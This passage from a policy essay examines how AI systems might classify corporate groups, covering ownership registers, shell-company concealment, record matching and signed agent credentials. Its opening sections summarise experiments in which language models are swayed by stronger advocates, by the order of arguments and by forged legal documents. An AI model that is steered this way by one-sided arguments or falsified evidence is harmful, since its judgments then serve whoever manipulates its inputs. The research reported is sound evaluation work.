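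Each advocate argued either side at random, so each would win about half the time if only the merits counted. Across the 20 set-ups, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to more than 90% of the time. In the six set-ups that used large commercial models, that range was 66% to 79%. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a point that the judge would otherwise miss. Advocates who had seen the arguments from the real case beat otherwise identical advocates in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

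Dogwood's complaint would often be one-sided, because nobody would be there to argue that it belongs with Alder. Suttle and Lillis tested this by asking a model to decide a case without arguments and then giving it a strong argument for the other side. The model saw the argument either in a fresh conversation or after its own first answer. The table shows how often it changed its decision, using the higher reasoning setting where there were two:

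| Model | Fresh conversation | After its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% |

A developer using Claude Sonnet 4.5 should send Dogwood's appeal to a fresh copy of the model, without the refusal in its context. Doing the same with DeepSeek would make it easier to persuade, so developers need to test the model they use.

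Reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suttle and Lillis attribute these changes to order, not just random variation, but the evidence for Gemini is weak. At its lower reasoning setting and with no arguments to consider, Gemini gave its less common answer in 11% of runs, so two identical prompts would give different answers at least 11% of the time. Claude gave its less common answer in only 3% of runs. Random variation could therefore explain changes in at most 6% of its trials, so order probably did affect its answers.

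Dogwood might also submit misleading documents. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it. Models answered them without documents, with the real documents, and with versions that had altered dates, scope or legal relationships. The prompt allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

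| Model | No documents | Real documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

The two larger models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the altered documents pulled them toward wrong answers. When Molfetta and colleagues altered only a fifth of the passages, GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 88% with the real documents to about 36%.

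These models date from 2024 and 2025. It is debatable whether they made a mistake, because a lawyer who received a convincing forgery and couldn't consult the original might well believe it too. Whether or not they did, the consequence for a developer is much the same, because an AI that relies on Dogwood's own copy of its shareholder agreement may reach whatever conclusion that copy supports.

### An experiment with the Alder group

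The tasks above come from courts and statutes, and good results on them may not carry over to the boundaries of companies. A court receives a record that both sides have had a chance to challenge, and researchers can compare a model's answer with the court's. An AI that classifies Dogwood may have only a few contracts and no past ruling on the same question. An experiment on corporate boundaries could work like this:

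1. Write 32 files about Dogwood. Alder's stake is 10%, 30%, 49.9% or 60%, Alder either picks the chief executive or doesn't, and the two companies' computer systems and budgets are each either joint or separate.
2. Ask each model to apply the formal, ownership, control and functional tests in separate conversations. Repeat the questions with the facts in a different order, and with Dogwood making either wheelchairs or slot machines.
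3. Calculate the correct answers for the formal test and for an ownership test of "50 percent or more". For the other two tests, have 15 company lawyers judge each file independently, and call a file clear if at least 13 agree.
4. Count a wrong answer on a clear file as an error. On a borderline file, accept either answer, but record whether the model admits doubt and whether its answer changes with the order of the facts.
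5. Add arguments from strong and weak advocates for Dogwood, then forged board minutes, and count how many correct answers change.

The fourth step takes account of Posner and Saran's caution, because a model that uses real discretion on a borderline file makes no error. The files also allow a check that needs no lawyers, since each combination of the other facts appears with four different ownership stakes. A model that applies the functional test should give the same answer for all four, so if its answer changes at 60%, it is relying on the size of the stake instead.

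A similar set of files about Elm could test whether having a task to complete biases a model's judgment. In one version, the model would be an outside adjudicator deciding whether Birch and Elm are one organization. In the other, it would be Birch's agent and could complete its task only by entering Elm's server. If the model finds more integration in the same files as Birch's agent than as the adjudicator, its judgment isn't safe to use for a protective constraint, however well it scores as an adjudicator.

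Thirty-two versions of Dogwood would amount to little more than one case, so the full experiment would need many different corporate groups. The choice between a rule and a standard can depend on whether a model errs in 1% of cases or 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 separate cases for each test. A model that got all 128 of JusticeAxis's evaluation cases right could still have a true error rate of about 2%.

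A program can calculate the ownership answers for thousands of invented groups, but lawyers would have to judge every functional case. At $400 per judgment, having 15 lawyers judge 4,700 cases would cost about $28 million. Most developers would settle for a few hundred cases. That would be enough to expose a model with a 5% error rate, but not to reliably distinguish a 1% error rate from 0.5%.

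## Can anyone find out who owns a company? Registers and anonymous shell companies

A program can apply an ownership test to an invented corporate group because the file lists every shareholding, but a real company seldom comes with such a file. Suppose a developer has to refuse Alder, and a new company called Juniper asks for an account. The AI can't apply an ownership or control test until it knows who is behind Juniper. Many company registers list no shareholders, and others list only the legal owner, who may hold the shares for someone else.

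Governments have responded with registers of beneficial owners, mostly to catch criminals. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever names appear in its papers. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, gives the example of a plane carrying North Korean arms to Iran, which officials searched in Bangkok in 2009. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company.

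### How a register works

Registers differ, but most follow the same steps:

1. The law requires a company to identify its beneficial owners, send their details to a registrar and report any changes.
2. A threshold, usually 25% of the shares or votes, determines who counts. People who control the company in other ways count too.
3. The registrar, or an agent it has approved, may check each person's identity against a passport or similar document.
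4. The law determines who can see the entries. It may admit only the police, or banks and journalists as well, or everyone.
5. Companies and owners who file nothing, or lie, face fines and in serious cases prison.

The British register covers "people with significant control". According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a person can qualify by holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, having the power to appoint or remove directors, or influencing key decisions without formal ownership. One of its examples is a relative who no longer runs the family business but still approves its major financial decisions.

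Lawmakers designed these registers to identify people, but the developer wants to know about Alder. If Alder is a listed company whose largest shareholder owns 5%, no individual reaches 25% of Juniper, even if Alder owns all of Juniper. In Britain, Juniper would name Alder itself, provided that Alder is on the British register or trades on certain stock exchanges. In the European Union, Juniper would report its senior managers instead, and their names might not help an AI connect Juniper with Alder.

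### How an owner stays hidden

If Alder wants to hide its ownership of Juniper, it can pay one nominee to hold the shares and another to serve as director. Both privately promise to follow Alder's instructions, and the director may sign an undated letter of resignation so that Alder can remove him at any time. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) analyzes how such arrangements conceal who controls a shell company. The law normally requires Juniper to report whom the nominees act for, but the registrar sees only the nominees, who are real people with genuine passports.

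A trust can hide an owner without anyone lying. The trustee holds the shares in his own name and manages them for other people, the beneficiaries. In a discretionary trust, the trustee also decides how much each beneficiary gets, so perhaps no beneficiary has a right to a 25% share. Companies House lists a trustee with a large shareholding among its examples of people with significant control. An accurate entry might therefore name a lawyer who keeps none of Juniper's profits.

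Alder's founder could also put 96% of Juniper in the names of four cousins, 24% each, and keep 4% himself. Nobody then holds more than 25%, so the register may show no owner. British law adds the stakes together if the five have agreed to vote the same way, but the registrar would have to find out about the agreement.

Some owners file obviously false details. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) cites British entries for a Mr XXXXXX and for a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Filers did not have to provide proof at the time. These entries are easy to spot, but readers can't tell a plausible false name from a true one from the entry alone.

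Finally, Juniper's shares may belong to a company in a country that keeps no register of beneficial owners. A registrar in London can demand a name, but has no foreign record to check it against. In principle, an ownership test applies across borders, but each country's disclosure law covers only certain companies, and police powers usually stop at the border.

### Buying a company by email

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, three political scientists, tested how easily a stranger can get an untraceable company. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 incorporation agents (firms that set up companies for clients) in 182 countries. Each email said that the sender wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his business confidential. Nearly all asked which identity documents he would have to provide. International rules require agents to establish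 who their customers are. A reply met this standard only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

Agents failed to ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies: in 22% they asked for none, and in 26% they asked only for weaker documents, such as an uncertified copy of a passport. Most emails got no reply, so a customer would have had to approach about a dozen agents, on average, to get one offer that required no documents.

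The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. The table gives results from their international sample, as percentages of all emails sent:

| Version of the email | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant from a low-risk country | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Mentions the rules and penalties | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
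| Offers to pay extra for confidentiality | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Suggests corruption | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Suggests terrorist financing | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Among the agents who replied, between 28% and 37% asked for certified documents in every version of the email, so they were about equally careful with everyone, although the rules call for extra care with risky customers. Findley and colleagues stress that agents asked the suspicious customers for certified documents less often than the ordinary one. This is true as a share of all emails, but mainly because fewer agents replied to the suspicious customers. The offer of extra money reduced requests for certified documents, but agents' offers that required no documents fell as well, so the effect was less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests.

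Agents in tax havens were stricter about documents than agents in rich countries. A customer had to approach more than 25 agents in the havens to get an offer with no documents required, compared with about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, firms required no documents in 41.5% of replies, and only 10 firms asked for notarized ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries complied less than those in developing countries.

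The experiment measured offers, and an agent who offered a company by email might still have asked for a passport before completing the paperwork. It also does not show how many existing companies have untraceable owners. According to the paper, a large majority of shell companies serve legal purposes.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with more than 5,400 emails. Offers that required no documents rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because the list of agents had changed, but it gives no sign that a decade of stricter rules had made anonymous companies harder to buy. Banks approached in a companion experiment also paid little attention to risk, and ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial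 institutions* (2021) describes them as turning a blind eye. An AI shouldn't assume that a bank has established who owns Juniper just because Juniper has an account.

### The United States gives up most of its register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. From January 2024, the Act required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. After a series of lawsuits, the Treasury stopped enforcing the law against domestic companies in March 2025 and exempted them later that month. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, explain that a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, fewer than one in a thousand of the companies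 originally covered, and they don't have to name American owners. FinCEN also announced it would delete the information Americans had already reported.

The courts had not forced the Treasury to do this. A federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2025, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court later declined to hear two cases against it. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued over the exemption on October 27, 2026, seeking to restore reporting and stop the deletion. The exemption stays in force while the case proceeds.

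Banks must still ask many corporate customers for their owners' names when those customers open an account, though FinCEN has to revise that rule too. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) reports that financial advisers face widening gaps in the data they use to check clients. An AI developer has lost less, because the database was never open to the public. Only authorities and, with the customer's consent, financial institutions could use it, so a developer could not have looked up Juniper even in 2024.

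### Britain checks identities

Anyone can search the British register for free. Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity before forming a company, and people with significant control within 14 days of its formation. Existing companies had a year to comply. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by November 11, 2026, and another 11.4% were on the way to compliance or enforcement. The first prosecutions came in September, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

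The checks have exposed many errors. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data, or about one for every 160 verified appointments, and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. Missing owners may be a bigger problem. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that about 335,000 British companies, roughly one in twelve, declared that they had no person with significant control. Some of these declarations were surely right, since a company with five equal and independent owners has no such person.

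None of these figures measures how often the register names the wrong person. An identity check would stop an entry in the name of Mr Jesus Christ, but Alder's nominee would pass, because he gives his real name and the check doesn't establish whether he owns Juniper.

### Europe and the case for privacy

The European Union once required its members to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. Its Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. One of the challengers said publication exposed him and his family to risks such as fraud, kidnapping and extortion. The Court accepted that fighting money laundering can justify a serious intrusion into private life, but held that public access went beyond what was strictly necessary. An unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's investments, and once they had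 copied the data, the owner could hardly prevent its misuse. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries soon closed their registers to the public.

A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. Member states had until July 10, 2026 to adopt this part. Somebody about to do business with a company can also qualify, but only to avoid a link with money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. A developer that only wants to know whether Juniper belongs to Alder might not qualify. Registrars normally have 12 working days to decide, which is too long for an agent in the middle of a task. From July 2027, a new regulation will also lower the threshold from "more than 25%" to "25% or more", and the European Commission may set a lower one for riskier types of company.

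The Court's worry applies to many people who are not rich. A doctor whose clinic attracts threats has good reason to keep her name out of a database that anyone can copy. She will probably file accurately, while a criminal pays a nominee to be listed in his place, so an open register exposes honest owners more reliably than criminals. AI adds to the danger because it can search millions of entries and match them with property records and social media at very little cost.

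American opponents object to reporting owners at all, even to a closed database. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Center for Individual Rights (2026) argued that the Corporate Transparency Act burdened more than 30 million companies "merely because they exist". Hardy, Granwell and Danch (2025) report in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act* that the appeals court also rejected a claim that the law allowed unreasonable searches. But that ruling concerned a confidential database, so it only weakly supports publishing owners' names.

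Unlike closed registers, open ones let outsiders find mistakes that officials have missed. Britain keeps home addresses and full dates of birth off the public register and lets people at serious risk apply to hide more, which seems a fair compromise. A registrar could disclose even less to a developer. If the developer only needs to know whether Alder owns at least half of Juniper, the registrar can answer "yes" or "no" without naming anyone.

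### When no owner turns up

How much an AI can infer from a missing owner depends on how often honest companies lack one too. Suppose one new customer in a thousand is secretly Alder's. Suppose also that a search finds no owner for 99% of honest American companies and all of Alder's American fronts, but for only 5% of honest British companies and half of Alder's British fronts. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule gives:

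| Result of the search | Chance that the customer is Alder's |
|---|---|
| Before searching | 0.1% |
| American company, no owner found | 0.1% |
| British company, no owner found | 1% |
| British company, unconnected owner named | 0.05% |

The American result provides almost no evidence. The British one makes Juniper about ten times as likely to be a front, but an AI that refused every such company would still turn away about 100 innocent customers for each front. If half of the fronts use nominees, finding a name only halves the chance that a company is a front.

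An AI that finds no owner should therefore record the owner as unknown, without concluding that Juniper is independent or that it belongs to Alder. Under a protective constraint, the agent should stay out of Juniper's systems, because an unknown owner can't have given it permission. Under a restrictive constraint, the right response depends on what Alder could do with the service. Juniper can get help with a spreadsheet, but the developer should ask it for evidence of who owns it before giving it access to a model that can break into computer networks. A refusal is probably better evidence than the blank entry, though some honest owners will refuse for the reasons that persuaded the Court of Justice.

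## Can a machine trace a corporate group? Identifiers, ownership graphs and record matching

Suppose Juniper honestly tells the developer that its owner is a holding company in another country. From there, the chain of owners leads through several more companies to Alder. A program could trace this chain with an ownership graph, a network whose nodes are companies and people and whose links are shareholdings. Once the graph exists, the program can apply a 50 percent rule in a fraction of a second. Building the graph is much harder, because the records come from many registers, which use different names and numbers for the same company.

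### Codes for companies and their parents

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) gives a company the same code everywhere. In *The Know-Your-Business Business*, David Birch (2026) traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators couldn't readily tell which firms would suffer if another failed. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system under a committee of public authorities. Accredited issuers, such as Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange, assign the codes. An applicant supplies its official name and registered address, and the issuer checks them against public sources where it can. The company must renew the code every year.

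Each company also reports two parents. GLEIF defines the direct parent as the lowest company that consolidates the applicant, meaning it includes the applicant's accounts in its own as if the two were one business. The ultimate parent is the highest company that does so. GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* explains that regulators borrowed this definition from accounting because it works for both banks and manufacturers, American and international rules had grown more similar, and outside auditors regularly review how companies apply it. They accepted that accountants had designed it for another purpose, to inform investors.

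Accounting rules generally require a parent to consolidate the companies it controls, so the parent records are closer to a control test than to a count of shares. Alder would normally consolidate Birch and Elm. It might also consolidate Dogwood, if its auditors decide that a 30% stake and the power to choose the chief executive amount to control. Birch might leave out Cedar, because an owner of exactly half often can't control a company alone. A developer with a "50 percent or more" rule could therefore get wrong answers about Cedar and Dogwood if it used the parent records instead of shareholdings.

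A company can also report no parent at all. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* sorts the permitted reasons into three groups:

- Nobody consolidates the company. People may own it directly, its owners may not have to consolidate it, or its shareholders may be too scattered for anyone to control it.
- The information isn't public, because a law or contract forbids disclosure, disclosure would do harm, or the parent hasn't consented.
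- The parent has no LEI and doesn't agree to get one.

If Alder's founder personally owned all of Juniper, Juniper could truthfully report no parent. Nothing in the LEI records would then connect it with Alder.

### How much of the world the codes cover

GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts 3,106,013 active codes at the end of June 2026. Only 62% were in good standing, and the other 1.18 million or so had lapsed. A lapsed code still identifies its company, but the company hasn't confirmed its details on time, so the address or parent may be out of date. Japan renewed 89.8% of its codes, while China had a non-renewal rate of 97.8%, which makes the records harder to rely on when applying American export rules to Chinese companies.

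About 3.2 million companies, including some with retired codes, had answered the question about their direct parent:

| Answer | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| A parent with an LEI | 4% |
| A parent without an LEI | 4% |
| No parent under the accounting definition | 89% |
| Not public | 3% |

A program can follow a link from one code to another for roughly 130,000 companies. The codes' issuers had fully confirmed about half of these links from other sources, while 43% rested only on information the company had supplied.

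For comparison, David Birch cites a figure of more than 625 million businesses in Orbis, a commercial database owned by Moody's. By that count, about one business in 200 has an LEI, and about one in 5,000 has a direct parent that a program can look up by code. These ratios understate coverage of big groups, since most businesses are small and have no parent company. Companies mostly get an LEI because a financial regulation requires one, so a bank's subsidiaries will usually have codes and a new trading company like Juniper probably won't.

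### Matching two records

For everything without a shared code, the program needs entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same real company or person. The usual procedure is:

1. Clean the names. "BIRCH LIMITED" and "Birch Ltd." both become "birch".
2. Group the records into candidate pairs, for instance those that share an unusual word. Specialists call this step blocking.
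3. Compare the fields of each pair, such as name, town and telephone number.
4. Turn the agreements and disagreements into a score.
5. Accept high scores, reject low ones and send the rest to a person.

The second step is needed because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) used 114,230 companies, which form about 6.5 billion pairs. Keeping only pairs that shared a distinctive word cut this to 1.5 million.

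For the fourth step, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the classic method in 1969. For each field, let *m* be the probability that two records agree if they describe the same company, and *u* the probability that they agree if they describe different ones. The weights are:

```
if the field agrees:      log2( m / u )
if the field disagrees:   log2( (1 − m) / (1 − u) )
```

The program adds up the weights, and each additional point doubles the odds of a match. Different companies rarely share an unusual name, so its *u* is tiny and its weight is high.

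Suppose a customer list contains "Birch Ltd., Leeds, registered 2015", and a worldwide database of 50 million companies contains "BIRCH LIMITED, Leeds, 2015" with a different telephone number. With invented probabilities, the score is:

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name after cleaning | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.000001 | +19.9 |
| Town | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 |
| Year of registration | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.05 | +4.2 |
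| Telephone | Disagrees | 0.60 | 0.00001 | −1.3 |
| **Total** | | | | **+32.6** |

That score has to be added to the starting odds. The right company is one entry among 50 million, so the odds for any single entry start at 1 to 50 million, or −25.6 points. The sum is 7.0 points, which means the odds of a match are about 130 to 1, a probability of 99.2%. If the customer list didn't give a town, the probability would drop to about 13%, because the database would contain some 50 other companies called Birch and two or three of them would date from 2015.

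Adding the weights assumes that when two records belong to different companies, a match on one field doesn't make a match on another more likely. Corporate groups often violate this assumption. Birch Ltd and Birch Holdings Ltd may share an office, a telephone number and a founding year because one owns the other. If the cleaning step also strips out "Holdings", the program will probably treat parent and subsidiary as one company. A registration number or LEI on both records would prevent the mistake.

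### How accurate is the matching?

Language models now match records very well. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) collects 755,540 pairs of records from OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources from 45 jurisdictions. It scores each method by F1, which combines the share of claimed matches that are right and the share of true matches found. OpenSanctions' own rule-based program scored 91.3%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 99.0%, and a much smaller model that a company could run on its own computers scored 98.2%.

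These scores overstate how well every method works, because answering "same" to every pair would already score 87%. About a third of the pairs were also matches that followed automatically from other matches. Only 23% of the pairs concerned companies and other organizations, and the study reports no separate score for them. Still, the language models made far fewer false matches than the rule-based program, which wrongly matched 14.1% of all the pairs it compared, while GPT-4o wrongly matched 0.9%. In one case the program rated it almost certain that two men on a Pakistani list were the same person because they shared a name, although their fathers' names and identity numbers differed.

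The models' mistakes came mostly from names written in different alphabets and from small errors in dates or numbers, which they treated as proof that two records did not match. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025), which tested variations of Portuguese company names, found that abbreviations also remained a problem.

In the standard prompt for their tests, Smith and colleagues told models to answer "same" unless they found a contradiction. That is reasonable for a sanctions office that would rather check too many people than too few, but risky when matching shell companies, whose records may contain little more than a name and a country, leaving almost nothing that could contradict a match.

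### Parents and subsidiaries with different names

Recognizing one company in two records doesn't reveal who owns it. Gupta tested this separate task on American government contracts, in which each supplier reports its ultimate parent. The data gave 13,716 true links between a supplier and a different company above it. The table shows how many of them the best method based on comparing spelling could find:

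| Names of parent and subsidiary | Share of true links | Links found |
|---|---|---|
| Identical after cleaning | 55.0% | 100.0% |
| Share a distinctive word | 21.5% | 49.9% |
| Share no distinctive word | 23.5% | 4.2% |

A small neural network that compares meanings did little better on the last group, at 4.7%. One of Gupta's examples is Blue Aerospace, which belongs to HEICO, a link that can't be inferred from the two names.

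A matching program would seldom compare a parent and subsidiary with unrelated names, because it would rarely select them as a candidate pair. Gupta tried seven ways of choosing candidate pairs, including by address and by the sound of the name, and together they missed 93.2% of the links between companies with unrelated names. Addresses help little because the parent is often a holding company that does no business of its own. Only 5.9% of the parents appeared in the data as suppliers.

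To test whether the links with unrelated names were errors in the data, Gupta checked 794 of them against the lists of subsidiaries that American listed companies file with the securities regulator. The filings confirmed 64.2%, compared with 0.16% when each supplier was paired with a random wrong parent. The true share of correct links is probably higher, because companies may leave minor subsidiaries off the list.

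Gupta concludes that a program should look for ownership documents instead of comparing names more cleverly. The study didn't test large language models, which may have learned in training that HEICO owns Blue Aerospace or could search the filings for it. These models should work well for subsidiaries of listed companies, but they won't help with Juniper if no public document connects Juniper with Alder.

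Official data can also conflict. Gupta compared the parent companies named for 248 suppliers in two government sources that draw on the same registration. The two sources gave the same parent code in only 64.9% of cases and named clearly different parents in 18.5%. Some companies had changed hands between the dates of the two sources, some registrations lagged behind a takeover, and some registrations were wrong.

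### Errors along a chain

If five links lead from Alder to Juniper, a program has to get all five right. Suppose each link is 95% reliable and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole chain is right is

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95  =  0.95^5  ≈  0.77
```

To make the chain as a whole 95% reliable, each link would have to be about 99% reliable.

Real errors are often not independent. If one careless agent filed all five records, they may be right or wrong together, and the chain could be right as much as 95% of the time. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and the chain is right 75% of the time. Missing an earlier link also removes more of the group. If the program misses the last link, it loses only Juniper, but if it misses the first, it loses everything below Alder.

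The LEI record of the ultimate parent, where it exists, is a useful check because it links the bottom of the chain directly to the top. If that record is also 95% reliable and its errors are independent of the chain's, both will be right about 74% of the time. An AI could accept the answer when the two agree and have a person examine the other cases.

### One false merger

A missing link usually makes a group look too small, while a false match can make it look far too large because matches combine. As *TransClean* (De Meer Pardo and Braschler, 2025) explains, a program that matches record 1 with record 2, and record 2 with record 3, has implicitly matched records 1 and 3, even if it never compared them. If a program has correctly grouped 40 records of one company and 30 of another, a single false match between the two sets creates 40 × 30 = 1,200 false pairs.

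A false merge in an ownership graph also affects other companies. Suppose an unrelated Birch Ltd in another country heads a group of 300 companies, and a program merges it with Alder's Birch. Alder then appears to hold 60% of the unrelated Birch too, and all 300 companies below it appear to belong to Alder. If a program treats all connected companies as one group, a false link between two minor subsidiaries joins their entire groups.

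False links are hard to avoid at scale. A matcher that wrongly joined one in a thousand of Gupta's 1.5 million candidate pairs would create about 1,500 of them. The contract data already contained some, such as a moving company listed as the parent of 103 waste-management businesses. Gupta tried to remove these with an automatic rule that flagged parents whose names didn't fit their subsidiaries. The rule also flagged genuine conglomerates, so Gupta had to inspect the large families by hand.

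De Meer Pardo and Braschler also run the matcher on pairs of records linked only through other matches. If it matches record 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 but not 1 with 3, at least one of those results is wrong, and a person can start checking there. Across their experiments, this raised F1 by an average of 24 percentage points over ordinary pairwise matching. Shareholdings allow another simple check. If Birch is merged with an unrelated company, the combined record lists Alder's 60%, the small investors' 40% and the other company's own shareholders, for a total of 200%. A total above 100% signals a false merger, though the check fails when the register lists only some of the owners.

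If an AI is instructed to refuse Alder, this false merger makes it wrongly turn away 300 customers. The merger could do more harm by sending Birch's agent into the systems of a company unrelated to Alder.

### Signed credentials for AI agents

An agent could avoid name matching if it carried proof of which company it works for. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a digital credential that a company's representatives can use to prove whom they represent. It carries a cryptographic signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The vLEI became an international standard in 2024, and GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* records six new vLEI issuers for that year.

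Payment companies moved first on credentials for agents. In 2025 Visa and Google each published a protocol that lets an AI agent show a merchant that a customer has authorized it to buy something. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a discussion paper, proposes to extend the vLEI in a similar way with an "Agent Mandate Credential". For Birch's record-cleaning agent, it would work like this:

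1. An approved issuer gives Birch a credential tied to its LEI.
2. Birch's head of data gets a credential that proves her role at the company.
3. She signs a mandate for the agent, which sets out what it may do, with whom, within what limits and until when.
4. The agent presents all three credentials to any system it wants to use.
5. That system checks the signatures, makes sure that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the requested action with its terms.

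If Elm's server ran this check, the result would show that a named person at Birch had authorized the agent. It would also show that Birch's code differs from Elm's, so the mandate gives the agent no authority at Elm unless somebody there has granted it. This makes the formal test much easier to apply, because both sides can compare codes instead of guessing from names. If something goes wrong, the signed records also show who gave the order.

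GLEIF hasn't settled the proposed credential's exact format, or whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to another agent. The credential also can't yet prove that the software now running is the software the officer approved. GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the system has stored the necessary keys, and several seconds if it has to fetch them all. But a system that relies on stored information may accept a mandate that Birch revoked a minute earlier.

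A valid mandate also doesn't show who controls the company that issued it. Alder's nominee director at Juniper could sign a mandate that passes every check, just as he would pass a register's identity check. David Birch warns that if the company behind an agent is a shell, its credential is "just a well-signed statement about nobody". The developer could use the LEI in the credential to look up Juniper's parent, but if Alder's founder holds the shares himself, the record may correctly list no parent.

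## How much restructuring does each test invite?

Alder's founder can move Juniper's shares into his own name by signing a transfer form, without changing who runs Juniper or who uses what it buys. Whether he does depends on what Alder would gain from looking unconnected and what it would have to give up. Some tests are much harder to defeat than others.

### When restructuring pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes the general problem as a game with two moves. A designer publishes a rule for sorting applicants, and each applicant then changes their features if the better result is worth the effort or expense. In one example, a school selects children by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Once parents know the rule, they buy books, and the number predicts much less.

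A designer who expects this can adjust the rule in advance. Suppose access to an AI model is worth $1 million to any corporate group, and each percentage point of a subsidiary that an owner sells costs the owner $50,000 in fees and lost influence. (Buyers pay for the shares, so the owner doesn't lose their value.) If the developer refuses every company in which a banned owner holds 50% or more, banned owners with between 50% and about 70% will sell down to just under half. Alder would sell 10.1% of Birch, at a cost of $505,000, to gain access worth $1 million.

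To catch everyone who held a majority before the announcement, the developer has to set the threshold 20 points lower, at 30%. An owner who starts at 50% would have to spend more than $1 million to get below it, and won't. But owners who started between 30% and 50%, whom the developer never meant to catch, have to spend up to $1 million each to do the same. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is a general problem, because guarding against gaming also burdens people who already deserved the better result. If access is worth $3 million, the same arithmetic puts the threshold below zero, so no threshold works.

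### What each change costs

The table compares four ways for Alder's group to escape a refusal. It uses the British price for a new company, and the other figures are invented.

| Change | Cost | Test it defeats | What Alder loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a new company to place the orders | £100 and a day | Formal | Almost nothing |
| Sell 10.1% of Birch | $505,000 | Ownership, at 50% | A tenth of Birch's profits, for which it is paid |
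| Give up choosing Dogwood's chief executive | Hard to price | Control | Its say over Dogwood, unless she stays loyal |
| Separate Dogwood's staff, systems and budgets | $4 million | Functional | The benefits of working together |

Separation is the only change here that is sure to remove the danger a restrictive constraint usually targets. If Alder and Dogwood really stop sharing engineers and storerooms, chips sold to Dogwood stay at Dogwood, and the developer has no reason to regret serving it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) call this kind of change "improvement", as opposed to "gaming", which alters the measured feature but not what the designer cares about.

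That is a strong argument for the functional test, but it assumes that the AI sees the facts. Alder only has to change the evidence. If the AI judges integration by whether two companies share an email domain, one of them can buy a new domain for about $10. Managers can move their conversations from the shared system to their own phones, and Dogwood can sign its own purchase orders after a call from Alder. A functional test is therefore only as hard to defeat as the most easily faked evidence it relies on. Shareholdings are easier to hide than a working relationship if nobody looks closely, but perhaps harder to fake where a registrar checks them.

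### Ten subsidiaries, ten vetoes

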